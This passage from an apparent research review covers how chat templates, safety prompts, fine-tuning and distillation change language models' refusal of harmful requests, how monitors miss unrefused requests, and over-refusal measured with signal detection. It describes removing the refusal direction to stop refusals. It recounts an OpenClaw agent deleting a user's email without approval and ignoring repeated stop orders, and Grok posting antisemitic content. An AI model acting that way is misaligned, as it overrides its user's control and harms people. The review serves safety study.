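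Here *H* is a set of harmful requests, *S* is a set of harmless ones, and *h* is the activation at a chosen token of the prompt. Some researchers instead use requests the model refused for *H* and requests it answered for *S*. Leong and colleagues' compliance score uses the same difference with the sign reversed.

*Minionese* (2026), a study of safety in many languages, describes the 2024 experiment that made the refusal direction well known. Arditi and colleagues removed the direction from models' activations, and the models stopped refusing harmful requests. When they added it, the models refused harmless ones. So the direction is a cause of refusal, at least in the models tested.

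Researchers usually measure refusal at one of the template tokens. *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* (2026) uses the last token of the prompt for Qwen3-8B. For Llama-3.1-8B, it uses the fifth token from the end, which is the end-of-turn marker. In a prompt without a template, the fifth token from the end belongs to the user's message. A monitor that measures refusal at a fixed position would therefore read the wrong token without any warning.

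Refusal turned out to involve more than one direction. The review in *Minionese* cites work that found families of directions that can produce it. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) compares 11 groups of refusals and finds a different direction for each, but adding any of them has much the same effect, making the model refuse both harmful and harmless requests more often.

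*LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, by Zhao, Huang and colleagues, makes a revision that matters more for template faults, about where the model registers harm. It compared activations at the last token of the user's message with those at the last token of the template. At the end of the message, harmful requests grouped together whether or not the model refused them. At the end of the template, requests grouped by whether the model refused, so the harmful requests it answered grouped with the harmless ones.

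When the model was asked whether harmless requests could cause harm, adding the harmfulness direction from the end of the message changed its answer from no to yes. Adding the refusal direction generally left the answer at no, even though the same direction makes models refuse harmless requests.

On this account, the model represents a request as harmful before the template begins, and that representation leads to a refusal at the template tokens. A missing template would disrupt only the second step, so the model would answer the request fluently while still, in some internal sense, representing it as harmful.

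Recognising harm and refusing may be less separate in practice. *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses* (2026) measures the internal signals for both in one model and finds that they rise and fall together. Both signals were lower for requests the model answered than for those it refused. A monitor that relies on the harm signal could therefore miss many of the requests the model fails to refuse, which are the ones it is needed to catch.

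Budathoki and colleagues used the refusal direction to look for damage from distillation on harmless data. When the training examples used the chat template, the direction rotated a long way, with a cosine similarity to the original of 0.53 for Gemma, 0.54 for Qwen and 0.75 for Llama (1 means no rotation). With plain-text training examples, the similarity stayed between 0.97 and 0.99. They suggest that a long run of harmless replies after the role markers overwrites the link between those markers and refusal.

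That evidence is correlational, and one of the team's own results shows its limits. Plain-text training left Llama's direction almost unchanged at 0.97, yet the model's harmful-response rate on HarmBench rose from 12% to 30%. The team also measured every direction with the chat template in place, so it would have missed any change that plain-text training made to how the models process plain text.

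### A rival explanation: reverting to the base model

In a simpler account, the template region has no special role. Safety training uses correctly formatted text, so a model given unfamiliar formatting may revert to the behaviour it learned in pretraining. The harmful answers would then be one symptom of a general loss of fine-tuned behaviour.

That explanation is consistent with the result for Llama-3.2-3B but does not fully explain the one for Qwen-2.5-3B. Base models learn mostly from plain text, so plain text with no template should do the most damage. It did for Llama, but a partial template was worse than none for Qwen.

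If this account is right, ordinary skills should also decline along with refusal. CV screening was worse without a template, which supports the account. But with the stray space, Mistral-7B lost many refusals and little of its skill in maths, which is evidence against it.

The results from reinserting the header are even harder to reconcile with the account that unusual inputs push the model towards its base behaviour. An assistant header in the middle of an unfinished answer is a very unusual input, yet refusals returned when it was inserted. A defender of the account could reply that the header is the most familiar cue in the model's chat training, so it restores chat behaviour in general, including refusals.

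That reply brings the rival view close to a third, in which the template selects a character. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues, 2026) starts from the hypothesis that pretraining teaches a model to imitate many kinds of speaker, and that later training attaches one blend of them to the assistant role. The researchers inserted short moral reflections into about 10% of their pretraining documents, each after a special assistant token, and then trained the models on chat. These models resisted jailbreaks better than models trained without the reflections, but the benefits shrank when the chat data did not match the character from pretraining.

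If the assistant label selects the character, removing it should change the model's tone and values as well as its refusals, while removing a start-of-text marker should have much less effect. The token-removal results are consistent with these predictions, though only weakly for Gemma.

Pretraining probably contributes something on any of these accounts. *harmfulness directions in olmo*, an exploratory post on an open model, compares harmfulness directions taken at different stages of training. Directions from late pretraining could steer the finished chat model modestly, and those from any later stage steered it much more strongly. A model seems to form a rough representation of harm before it is trained on a chat template, and later training ties that representation more closely to behaviour.

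Two experiments could distinguish between the two explanations. The first would take a prompt with a damaged template region and patch in the activations from the same request in its correct format. If refusals returned while the rest of the text stayed unfamiliar, the template region would be responsible. The second would use Qi and colleagues' divergence measure to compare the chat model with its base model on prompts without a template. If the chat model is reverting to its base model, their predictions should become more similar on harmless requests as well as harmful ones. If the template region is the main cause, the change should be concentrated in the opening words of replies to harmful requests.

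## The same fine-tuned model served with different templates

Fine-tuning a chat model on harmless data can weaken its refusals, and the template used to serve the model affects how much weaker they are in deployment. Lyu and colleagues measured this by fine-tuning Llama-2-7B-Chat on GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems, with five templates. They then tested every fine-tuned model with all five templates and averaged the results over three training runs with different random seeds.

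For the safety test, the researchers compiled DirectHarm4, a set of 400 requests about malware, illegal drugs, phishing and disinformation. Fine-tuned models tend to answer requests in these four categories more readily than in others, but the requests are direct, with no tricks, so a well-trained model should refuse them. GPT-4 judged the answers.

### One model, five serving templates

Two of the templates are plain text without chat markers. One labels the problem "Question" and the reply "Answer". The other uses the wording and plain-text headings from Alpaca, an early instruction-following model. Budathoki and colleagues also tested this format. The plain chat template puts the question between Llama 2's instruction markers, and the Alpaca chat template puts the Alpaca wording between the same markers. The fifth template adds Meta's safety prompt to the plain chat template. This prompt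 instructs the model to give helpful but safe answers and lists kinds of content to avoid.

The table shows the results for the model trained with the plain chat template, next to those for the original model.

| Serving template | Harmful responses, original | Harmful responses, fine-tuned | Maths score, original | Maths score, fine-tuned |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Plain text | 11.75% | 34.08% | 15.31% | 25.12% |
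| Alpaca text | 16.25% | 33.50% | 9.10% | 20.82% |
| Plain chat | 2.75% | 11.00% | 20.32% | 33.39% |
| Alpaca chat | 4.75% | 20.50% | 20.62% | 24.74% |
| Chat with safety prompt | 0.00% | 1.08% | 6.52% | 30.00% |

The fine-tuned weights are the same in every row, yet the harmful-response rate ranges from about 1% to 34%. Chance does not explain this range, because the standard deviation between training runs was at most 3.75 percentage points for any of the five rates. The templates that were least safe for the original model were still the least safe after fine-tuning, so the maths training worsened weaknesses the model already had.

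A maths test would reveal three of the possible mistakes. Serving this model with either of the two plain-text templates, or with the Alpaca chat template, lowers its accuracy by at least eight points. A developer who measured accuracy before and after deployment would therefore have a reason to check the format.

A safety test can miss the damage if its requests don't expose it. When served in its training format, the same model gave harmful answers to 11.00% of requests on DirectHarm4 but only 0.26% on AdvBench. A team that tested only on AdvBench would have concluded that the fine-tuning was harmless.

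### Pure Tuning, Safe Testing

Lyu and colleagues recommend the combination in the last row, fine-tuning without a safety prompt and then serving with one, which they call Pure Tuning, Safe Testing. This contradicts the usual advice to serve a model in the format used to train it. Developers follow that advice because models perform best on input that resembles their training data. The maths results support it, since each of the five fine-tuned models scored highest in its own training format.

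The safety results showed the reverse pattern. The next table gives the harmful-response rate on DirectHarm4 for each training template under each of the three chat-style serving templates.

| Training template | Served with plain chat | Served with Alpaca chat | Served with safety prompt |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None (original model) | 2.75% | 4.75% | 0.00% |
| Plain text | 7.83% | 9.42% | 0.42% |
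| Alpaca text | 4.92% | 11.00% | 0.08% |
| Plain chat | 11.00% | 20.50% | 1.08% |
| Alpaca chat | 8.08% | 46.42% | 1.00% |
| Chat with safety prompt | 6.83% | 18.92% | 18.08% |

In each column, the model trained with that same template has the highest rate. Including the safety prompt in both training and serving, as a cautious developer might, raised the rate from 0.00% to 18.08%, which is worse than the 11.00% from leaving the prompt out of both.

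A plausible reason is that every maths example shows the model complying. Putting the safety prompt before thousands of these examples teaches the model to associate the prompt with compliance, while leaving it out of training largely preserves its earlier association with caution. This would fit another of the team's tests, in which models trained with Meta's safety prompt still lost a noticeable amount of safety when served with differently worded safety prompts. The training had apparently weakened the response to safety prompts in general.

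Lyu and colleagues say their understanding of the mechanism is limited. They suggest that the model can combine a skill learned in one template with safety constraints stated in another.

The model trained with the plain chat template became less safe when served with any template except the one with the safety prompt, so a mismatch between training and serving does not protect a model by itself. Adding the safety prompt works because it keeps the chat markers and only adds an instruction that the model already responded to.

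Adding the safety prompt lowers accuracy more when the rest of the template also changes. The original model's best maths score was 20.62%. After plain chat training, the model scored 33.39% without the safety prompt and 30.00% with it, so it kept roughly three-quarters of its gain. After Alpaca chat training, adding the safety prompt also meant switching away from the Alpaca wording, and the model scored only 21.76%, losing nearly all the benefit of fine-tuning.

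A shorter safety prompt, which reminds the model to be responsible both before and after the user's question, did better than Meta's on both measures, with a harmful-response rate of 0.17% and a maths score of 31.26%. Stopping training early was a poorer alternative, because accuracy and harmful responses generally rose together during training.

Protection was weaker against deliberate attacks. The team tested 100 harmful requests, each followed by text that an algorithm had optimised to defeat refusals. With the recommended combination, the fine-tuned model gave harmful answers to 15% of them, compared with 2% for the original model with the same safety prompt.

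### If the deployer forgets the safety prompt

Pure Tuning, Safe Testing depends on the deployer remembering an instruction. If the deployer forgets it, the model trained with plain chat runs in its training format, and its harmful-response rate rises from 1.08% to 11.00%, or from about four harmful answers to 44 in the 400 requests. The maths score also rises, from 30.00% to 33.39%, so a team that monitors only task performance would see the mistake as an improvement.

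The same test on other models and tasks shows how much can depend on the prompt. All the figures are harmful-response rates on DirectHarm4.

| Model and training data | Prompt in serving only | Prompt in neither | Prompt in both |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 2, school maths | 1.08% | 11.00% | 18.08% |
| Llama 2, general reasoning (OpenOrca) | 2.50% | 36.25% | 21.50% |
| Llama 2, medical questions (ChatDoctor) | 1.50% | 3.05% | 3.75% |
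| GPT-3.5 Turbo, school maths | 4.50% | 22.75% | 27.00% |
| Mistral-7B, school maths | 19.00% | 77.25% | 48.00% |

Using the prompt only when serving the model gave the lowest rate of harmful answers in every case, although the differences for ChatDoctor are small. Mistral still gave harmful answers to almost a fifth of requests. The drop in accuracy seen with Llama 2 on maths was unusual. GPT-3.5 lost 0.3 points when served with the prompt, and Mistral and the OpenOrca model lost almost nothing. Only the main Llama 2 maths experiment repeated the training with several seeds, so the other results are less certain.

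GPT-3.5 is a closed model that customers fine-tune through OpenAI's service, so forgetting the prompt is a risk there too.

Training with the safety prompt has the opposite weakness. Llama 2 trained that way on maths was less harmful when the prompt was missing (6.83%) than when it was present (18.08%). If *p* is the share of requests that reach the model without the prompt, the two approaches are equally safe when

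$$1.08(1-p) + 11.00\,p = 18.08(1-p) + 6.83\,p$$

which gives *p* ≈ 0.80. Leaving the prompt out of training is therefore safer unless about four-fifths of requests arrive without it. Occasional omissions would not cancel the benefit, but one forgotten setting can remove the prompt from every request.

A developer can reduce the dependence on a safety prompt by adding examples of refusal to the training data. Lyu and colleagues mixed 2,483 harmful requests, each paired with a safe answer, into the maths problems. For the model trained and served with plain chat, this cut the harmful-response rate on DirectHarm4 from 11.00% to 0.25% without a safety prompt. But the added examples resembled the test requests, and they helped less with 100 requests the team wrote that begin like a maths problem and end by asking for something harmful. The rate on those fell from 22% to 14%, or to 4% when the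 deployer also used the safety prompt.

Some defences make safety behaviour depend even more on the template. *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, describes a method in which a fine-tuning service puts a secret string of 150 random tokens before its safety examples, then before every user's message to trigger safe behaviour. The survey notes that the service must control the string in both training and serving, so the method suits open-weights models poorly.

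In *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs*, Latif, Dailey and colleagues (2026) took the opposite approach to Lyu and colleagues. They trained VibeThinker-3B, a small reasoning model, with a safety prompt and tested it without one, because they assumed that users of open models would not reliably include the prompt. The model's unsafe rate fell from 15.4% to 9.9%, while its maths accuracy fell only slightly, from 93.0% to 92.5%.

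This is consistent with the 18.08% result because the training had a different purpose. Half of the 30 training requests were harmful, and the model earned a higher reward for refusing them. The safety prompt was included to produce more refusals for the training to reinforce, whereas the maths data contained nothing to refuse. But the prompt is not enough to make such training work. A second training method, with the same prompt and reward but more data, left the rate almost unchanged at 15.2%. The successful method had only one training run, and a rate of 9.9% still leaves many harmful answers.

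### Distillation with and without chat markers

Budathoki and colleagues changed more of the training format. They left out the chat markers entirely during training, then served the models with the normal chat template. Their three small models, the students, learned from larger models of the same families on a set of about 11,000 harmless instructions and answers. The training minimised

$$\mathcal{L} = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{answer}} + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{teacher}}$$

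The first term rewards predicting the reference answer, and the second rewards matching the probabilities that the larger teacher model assigns to each possible next token. The team used LoRA, which freezes the original weights and trains a small set of added ones.

| Student and training format | SORRY-Bench | HarmBench | Task score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama-3.2-3B, original | 26.72% | 12.18% | 19.84 |
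| Llama, trained without chat template | 27.36% | 29.81% | 24.75 |
| Llama, trained with chat template | 30.86% | 39.75% | 29.03 |
| Gemma-2-2B, original | 16.04% | 11.56% | 22.35 |
| Gemma, trained without chat template | 19.18% | 14.25% | 23.63 |
| Gemma, trained with chat template | 51.36% | 19.56% | 30.18 |
| Qwen-2.5-3B, original | 36.29% | 17.69% | 22.46 |
| Qwen, trained without chat template | 34.93% | 17.81% | 23.96 |
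| Qwen, trained with chat template | 40.99% | 30.81% | 28.95 |

Training with the chat template led to more harmful responses than training without it in all six comparisons. Gemma changed most. Its harmful response rate on SORRY-Bench rose from 16.04% to 51.36% when it was trained with the template, but only to 19.18% when it was trained without it. The task score measures the overlap between a model's answers and reference answers to ordinary instructions.

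The effect did not require distillation. Ordinary fine-tuning on the same data with the chat template raised Gemma's rate to 53.18%. The rate for the larger Gemma-2-9B rose from 12.05% to 46.36% with the template but only to 12.58% without it, so the problem is not confined to very small models.

Training without the template also taught the models much less. Gemma's task score rose by 1.3 points, compared with 7.8 with the template. They may have kept more of their refusals because the training changed their behaviour less in the test format.

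Budathoki and colleagues reject weaker learning as the explanation because Llama distilled without the template had a lower task score but a higher HarmBench rate than Llama fine-tuned with it. Their argument relies on a HarmBench rate of 29.81%, which is out of line with their other results. When they repeated the distillation with two different ways of matching the teacher, Llama trained without the template had HarmBench rates of about 12.5%, close to the original. Weaker learning therefore remains a good explanation for part of the difference.

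Training without the chat template also disturbed the models less internally. The team measured the rotation of the refusal direction and how far apart harmful and harmless requests lay along it. In Gemma, this gap fell from 369 to 176 after training with the template, but only to 356 without it. Qwen's fell from 118 to 83 with the template and to 111 without it. Llama's stayed close to 20 either way, even though its HarmBench rate more than tripled with the template, so the gap is an unreliable warning sign.

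In a small test on 40 harmful requests, adding the original model's refusal direction back to the students trained without the template lowered the rate for all three families. For Llama, it fell from 15% to 5%.

Budathoki and colleagues also varied the student's and teacher's formats separately. Gemma's SORRY-Bench rate was 51.36% when both used the chat template, 18.33% when only the student did, 16.90% when only the teacher did and 19.18% when neither did. They concluded that the student's format is the main cause of the loss, but these results support only the narrower conclusion that the loss was large when both used the template. The 18.33% is surprising because half of the student's training signal was then the same as in ordinary chat-template fine-tuning, which raised the rate to 53.18%.

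Mixing the two formats in training was a limited compromise. With half of the examples in each format, Gemma's task score was 29.60, so it got about nine-tenths of the extra gain from using only the chat template. Its SORRY-Bench rate was 38.94%, which reflects about three-fifths of the extra harm. With four-fifths of the examples in the chat template, the rate was 44.39% and the task score no longer improved much. Mixing is better than using only the chat template if a developer needs the higher task score, but it leaves Gemma more than twice as likely as the original model to give a harmful answer.

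### Damage to the weights and errors in serving

A deployer can also serve the distilled models incorrectly. The table gives Gemma's SORRY-Bench rate with the correct chat template and with plain-text headings in its place.

| Gemma-2-2B | Served with chat template | Served with plain-text headings |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Original | 16.04% | 19.92% |
| Trained without chat template | 19.18% | 40.99% |
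| Trained with chat template | 51.36% | 71.51% |

The middle row has the same weakness as Pure Tuning, Safe Testing. The model is fairly safe when the serving format differs from the training format, but much less safe if a mistake makes the two match.

The other rows show the effect of each cause separately. The serving error alone added 3.9 points to the original model's rate, and training with the chat template alone added 35.3. Together they added 55.5, about 16 more than the sum. The pattern was similar for Llama 2 in the maths experiment, where serving the original model as plain text instead of plain chat added 9.0 points, training with plain chat added 8.3, and doing both added 31.3.

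The two changes together sometimes raise the risk by less than the sum of their separate effects, as they did for Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen on HarmBench. A developer therefore can't estimate the combined risk by measuring each change separately, and has to test the fine-tuned model in the exact format that users will get.

Restoring the correct template fixes the serving error but not any loss of safety caused by the fine-tuning itself, which can be large. In *When Safety Routing Breaks*, Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned all the weights of Llama-3.1-8B on 100 harmless examples from the Alpaca data, which took about 25 updates. The model's harmful-response rate rose from 6.2% to 75.4%. Qwen-2.5-7B's rate rose from 7.3% to 63.6%.

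Ordinary tests showed some of that damage. Llama's score on MMLU, a general-knowledge exam, fell from 68.6% to 55.0%. Qwen's fell by less than five points, which a busy team might accept as a side effect of specialising the model.

Guo and colleagues found that the information needed for refusal was still present. They copied the final-layer activation from the safe model into the damaged one, at the position where the reply begins. This restored 96.9% of the original preference for refusal words over compliant ones. Ten examples of refusal were enough to bring the measured rate back to 0% after training on 100 harmless examples, and 50 were enough after training on 5,000.

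Starting each reply with words such as "I'm sorry" also reduced harmful answers without changing the weights. In a version of Llama with extra safety training, this lowered the rate of harmful answers after the harmless fine-tuning from 59.6% to 2.1%.

If a fine-tuned model starts refusing harmful requests again after the deployer adds a safety prompt, its weights may still be damaged, with the prompt only compensating. Comparing the original and fine-tuned models in the same format is more informative, because any difference comes from the weights. When the same model behaves differently in two formats, the cause is how it is served.

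The effect of fine-tuning on safety varies considerably. With LoRA instead of full fine-tuning, the same 100 examples lowered Llama-3.1-8B's rate slightly, to 2.4%, but 5,000 examples raised it to 44.8%. *RefusalGuard* (2026) reports that two models lost a substantial amount of safety after LoRA training on maths problems, though less than after training on harmful data. *Efficiency vs. Alignment* (2025) found that several lightweight methods did not change safety in a consistent direction. LoRA and a similar method more often improved it, while methods that train an artificial prompt tended to reduce it.

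Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, found surprisingly large differences in safety scores after seemingly trivial changes to the fine-tuning procedure. A good score for one team's model is therefore weak evidence that another team's model is safe, even if both teams used the same method. Fraser and colleagues think most well-meaning developers don't know that their model has become less safe.

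### Who supplies the safety prompt

Some developers once provided a safety prompt by default, as Lyu and colleagues describe for Llama 2. Meta had the model write safe answers with a safety prompt, then trained it on those answers without the prompt, which put some of the prompt's effect into the weights. Meta still used a safety prompt in all the evaluations in its technical report and made it the default in the official code.

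In August 2023, Meta removed that default prompt because the model was refusing too many harmless requests, but kept it available as an example. The change looks reasonable for the original Llama 2, where removing the prompt raised the rate on DirectHarm4 from 0.00% to 2.75% and the maths score from 6.52% to 20.32%. After fine-tuning on OpenOrca, however, omitting the prompt raised the DirectHarm4 rate from 2.50% to 36.25%, so a default that seems dispensable for the original model can matter much more for models that other people build from it.

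In its *Llama 2* paper (2023), Meta tells developers to test and tune the model for safety in their own application before deployment. A developer could follow that advice but test with the safety prompt and deploy without it, in which case the tests would not measure the safety of the deployed system.

Safety prompts generally increase false refusals. *PsychoSafe* (2026) tested a safety prompt on XSTest, which pairs harmless requests that sound alarming with similar but unsafe ones. The prompt raised a base model's refusals of unsafe requests from 59.0% to 78.5%, and its refusals of harmless ones from 13.2% to 24.0%.

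A safety prompt could do this by helping the model to recognise harm or by making it refuse more of everything. Gupta and Tanwisuth (2026), in *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety*, separated the two effects with signal detection theory, a method from psychology. If *H* is the share of unsafe requests that a model refuses and *F* is the share of safe ones,

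$$d' = z(H) - z(F), \qquad c = -\tfrac{1}{2}\,[\,z(H) + z(F)\,]$$

where *z* converts each share to a position on the standard normal curve. A higher *d′* means that the model's refusals distinguish unsafe requests from safe ones better. A lower *c* means that it is more willing to refuse in general.

Across 13 models, making the system prompt's instructions more explicit and adding a rule for uncertain cases lowered *c* from 0.506 to 0.363 on average, while *d′* stayed close to 2.4. The evidence is stronger for the ten open-weights models, because the three strongest models were tested on only 28 to 30 requests each.

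The PsychoSafe figures fit this pattern. The same formulas give a *d′* of 1.34 before the safety prompt is added and 1.50 after, while *c* falls from 0.44 to −0.04. Forgetting such a prompt therefore mainly reduces the model's tendency to refuse. Users would then complain less about unnecessary refusals, which makes the mistake harder to notice.

Unlike Meta's earlier advice, the system prompt it recommends for Llama 4, reproduced in *Suggested System Prompt*, is meant to reduce false refusals and "preachy" language rather than to serve as a safety prompt.

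MosaicML, the developer of the MPT models, built a default system prompt into the tokeniser for two of its chat models. If the deployer supplied no system prompt, the tokeniser added one describing a "helpful and honest" assistant. This protects deployers who leave the system prompt out, but not those who write one about travel or medicine without realising that it replaces the default. Unlike Meta's default prompt, MosaicML's does not mention harm.

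Mistral published a safety prompt with its first 7-billion-weight chat model but left it off by default, and customers could turn it on with a single setting. Lyu and colleagues tested a later version of the model and found that, before any fine-tuning, adding Meta's safety prompt lowered its harmful-response rate on DirectHarm4 from 50.00% to 4.50%. Nearly half of the safe responses the model gave with that prompt therefore depended on having a safety prompt.

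Mistral AI's *Safe Prompt* page now marks the setting as deprecated. The company's *Moderation & Guardrailing* page recommends either a separate service that classifies text or moderation rules, which don't rely on the model obeying a prompt but which the customer still has to include in each request. Google Cloud's *System instructions for safety* still offers customers sample wording, including an instruction not to assist with illegal activities.

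## Instructions altered or lost before they reached the model: Grok in 2025 and OpenClaw in 2026

The errors covered so far change the format around a conversation and weaken the model's trained refusals. Software can also format a conversation correctly but send the wrong instructions. In July 2025, the chatbot Grok posted antisemitic messages after a code update added old instructions to its prompt, according to its developer, xAI. In February 2026, an email agent deleted messages after apparently losing its user's instruction to wait for approval. No one has shown that either case involved damage to trained refusals.

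### Sixteen hours of old instructions

Grok replies to posts on the social network X when a user tags it. On 4 July 2025 Elon Musk, who owns both X and xAI, announced that Grok had improved significantly. xAI changed Grok's system prompt that weekend. According to NPR's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* (2025), xAI added instructions to "not shy away from making claims which are politically incorrect" if they were well substantiated, and to assume that subjective viewpoints from the media are biased.

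xAI dates the error itself to about 11 p.m. Pacific time on Monday 7 July. Its statement, quoted in Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025), blames an update to code upstream of the bot, which handled requests before they reached the model. The update brought back a set of deprecated instructions, meaning ones that xAI had stopped using. The next day Grok praised Hitler, called itself "MechaHitler" and posted stereotypes about Jews. xAI noticed the posts that morning and disabled the bot shortly after 3 p.m., about 16 hours after the update. Users could still talk to Grok in a private tab, KEYT reports, and xAI said that the fault affected no other service built on its models.

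The old instructions were mostly about tone. xAI ran experiments to find which lines caused the behaviour and blamed three. One described Grok as "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct". Another told it to reflect the tone, context and language of the post it was answering, and the third told it to reply like a human and keep things engaging. None mentions Jews, Hitler or violence, but a bot that copies the tone of an extremist thread will write extremist replies. xAI concluded that the lines had led Grok to match earlier posts when it should have answered responsibly or refused.

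Grok may have refused less than usual that day because its instructions steered it towards agreement. If xAI's account is right, the weights had not changed. The same instructions also included harmless lines, such as one about replying in the language of the post, so someone skimming the prompt could easily have missed the problem.

xAI deleted the old instructions, restructured the code and published the bot's new prompt. It also simulated the posts and threads that had set off the bad replies, to check that they no longer did, and added monitoring and pre-release checks. The company already tested new models both alone and as part of the bot. The extra checks suggest that changes to the surrounding code had received less scrutiny.

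### Reasons to doubt xAI's account

The company's explanation changed over four days. In its first statement, quoted in Engadget's *How exactly did Grok go full 'MechaHitler?'*, it mentioned updating the model "where training could be improved". On 9 July Musk said that Grok had been too compliant with users and too easy to manipulate, and he later blamed "a system prompt regression", as PC Gamer reports. The company gave its full account of the old instructions late on 11 July. Musk's explanations are compatible with that account, since a bot told to match other people's tone is easy to manipulate. The first statement fits less well, because mentioning training suggests a problem in the weights.

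The deliberate change to the prompt is a bigger difficulty. On Tuesday 8 July, Grok was apparently running with both the old lines and the new ones added that weekend, and both encouraged it to offend. NPR traces the posts to the weekend change, and xAI removed the "politically incorrect" line that Tuesday. *Users accuse Elon Musk's Grok of a rightward tilt* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025) reported that morning that users had already connected the change with a shift in Grok's answers.

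xAI had also blamed unauthorised or mistaken prompt changes before. Czopek (2025), in *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?*, describes two earlier cases. In February 2025, users found an instruction to ignore sources that accused Musk or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation. An xAI engineer said that an employee had added it without understanding the company's culture. In May, Grok began to mention "white genocide" in South Africa when people asked about baseball or taxes. xAI blamed an unauthorised change to the prompt, made at about 3:15 a.m. on 14 May according to the statement that Platformer quotes.

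After the May incident, xAI promised to publish its prompts and to stop employees from changing them without review. Neither measure prevented the July error. A published prompt shows what a company intends to send, but code can still add text to the prompt before it reaches the model.

Solomon Messing, a researcher at New York University who once worked at Twitter, told Engadget that a change in training was more likely than a system prompt to have caused Grok's hateful output. Developers who want to prevent such output would normally train the model against it or filter its replies. Messing said that relying on one line of a prompt would be like attaching a plane's wings with duct tape. Messing was talking about the deliberate "politically incorrect" line and spoke before xAI published its account of the old instructions.

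A later test by the *New York Times* shows that a prompt can have a large effect without any retraining. Reporters put 41 political questions to Grok under system prompts that xAI had used at different times, according to The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok's answers*. When asked whether the left or the right had been more violent since 2016, Grok declined to answer under the May prompt, but under the 6 July prompt it said that the left was associated with more violent incidents. A version for businesses that runs without these prompts gave more neutral answers. The questions were about ordinary politics, so the test does not show that either set of instructions could make Grok praise Hitler.

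The timing supports xAI's account. The deliberate line had been in the prompt since the weekend, but the crisis came within hours of the code update. xAI also restored the line on 15 July, which suggests that it did not consider the line dangerous by itself. The old instructions therefore probably contributed. But xAI's statement doesn't include rates of bad replies with and without each line, so outsiders cannot tell how much the deliberate change added, or whether the old instructions would have caused the same damage alone.

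### The agent that did not wait for approval

OpenClaw is an open-source agent that uses a language model to carry out tasks by running commands on the user's computer. Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta's superintelligence lab, used it to sort email. In a post on X on 23 February 2026, reproduced by Willison (2026), Yue described asking it to check an inbox and "suggest what you would archive or delete, don't action until I tell you to". The same workflow had worked for weeks on a small test inbox, but on Yue's real inbox the agent began to delete mail.

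A screenshot shows Yue asking at 6:00 p.m. what the agent was doing. Over the next three minutes Yue told it not to do that, then told it to stop, then typed "STOP OPENCLAW", but the agent kept running commands to remove old messages. Yue could not stop it from a phone and had to run to the computer. According to Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails*, Yue ended it by killing every process on the machine. That article puts the loss at hundreds of emails, while Goldman (2026) reports in *AI agents that do your work while you sleep sound great* that the agent deleted the entire inbox.

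Yue believes the real inbox was large enough to trigger context compaction, which lost the original instruction. This is plausible, but Yue did not consider it fully settled. When someone on X suggested that other instructions had told the agent to be proactive, Yue replied that those lines had been deleted beforehand but that the search might have missed one.

A lost instruction also doesn't explain why the agent ignored new orders to stop. The software may not have passed those messages to the model during a task, but that is a guess.

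The agent's apology for breaking the instruction does not help identify the cause, because a model can produce such an apology whether or not the instruction was in its input when it acted. Models' explanations of their own behaviour are also unreliable. On the evening of 8 July, for example, Grok attributed its posts to "an earlier model iteration", which contradicts xAI's later account.

### Truncation and compaction with a small token budget

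An agent fills its input limit quickly, because the text of everything it reads joins the conversation. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Context Compaction*, write the trigger for shortening the conversation as

$$\ell(H) \geq \alpha L$$

where *ℓ*(*H*) is the length of the conversation so far in tokens, *L* is the model's limit and *α* is the fraction of the limit at which the software acts.

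Suppose the limit is 8,000 tokens and the software acts at 80% of it, or 6,400 tokens. The system prompt takes up 300 tokens, the user's message with the instruction to wait 100, and each email adds 500. Real limits are much larger, often between 128,000 and a million tokens, but the arithmetic is the same.

| Point in the session | Tokens in use | Is the user's rule present? |
| --- | --- | --- |
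| Test inbox, all 5 emails read | 2,900 | Yes |
| Real inbox, 12 emails read | 6,400 | Yes, but the software now acts |
| After truncation to the system prompt and the newest 6 emails | 3,300 | No |
| After compaction to the system prompt and a 400-token summary without the rule | 700 | No |
| After compaction to the system prompt and a 430-token summary with the rule | 730 | Yes |

Truncation, which cuts the oldest messages first, removes the user's rule because it opened the conversation, whatever its wording.

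In compaction, a language model summarizes the conversation, and the software replaces the original messages with the summary. The summary might correctly record that the task is to clean up an inbox, that the agent has read 12 emails, that nine are advertisements suitable for deletion, and that the next step is to continue. This is enough for the agent to keep working, but it leaves out the instruction to wait, so the agent may start deleting emails.

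In this example, the test inbox never reaches the trigger. Weeks of success on it would reveal nothing about what happens after compaction.

Wang and colleagues re-created Yue's case with gpt-oss-120b and a summarising prompt chosen to match the incident. The agent could list, read and delete emails, and the user told it not to act until instructed. The conversation was compacted once it passed 100,000 tokens. The user then sent a short message, such as "continue", that did not authorise any deletion. They ran 100 sessions, using 20 random seeds and five versions of that message.

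The agent deleted nothing before compaction in any of the 100 sessions, but afterwards it deleted emails without approval in 30. The summary kept the rule in only 25 sessions, and the agent deleted emails in two of those. It did so in 28 of the 75 sessions where the summary omitted the rule. Losing the rule made deletions much more likely, although most sessions without it still had none. When the user repeated the rule in the first message after compaction, the number of sessions with deletions fell from 30 to 13.

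This shows that the failure Yue diagnosed can happen, and fairly often, but not that it happened to Yue, whose agent may have used a different model and different instructions.

### How often rules survive

The same team built a larger test with 15 rules of different kinds, such as limits on what an assistant may do or reveal. They placed each rule in long conversations, usually at the start, and had another model judge whether the compacted version still contained it. On average, the methods they tested kept 17% of the rules.

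Retention fell sharply as conversations got longer. At 10,000 tokens, it reached about 90% on one set of agent conversations. At 100,000 tokens, gpt-oss-120b kept 36% of the rules on that set with the better of two summarising prompts. Rules near the end of a conversation usually survived more often than rules near the start. Users can't solve the problem by phrasing their instructions more firmly, because even labelling a rule as important raised retention only from 24% to 38% in one comparison.

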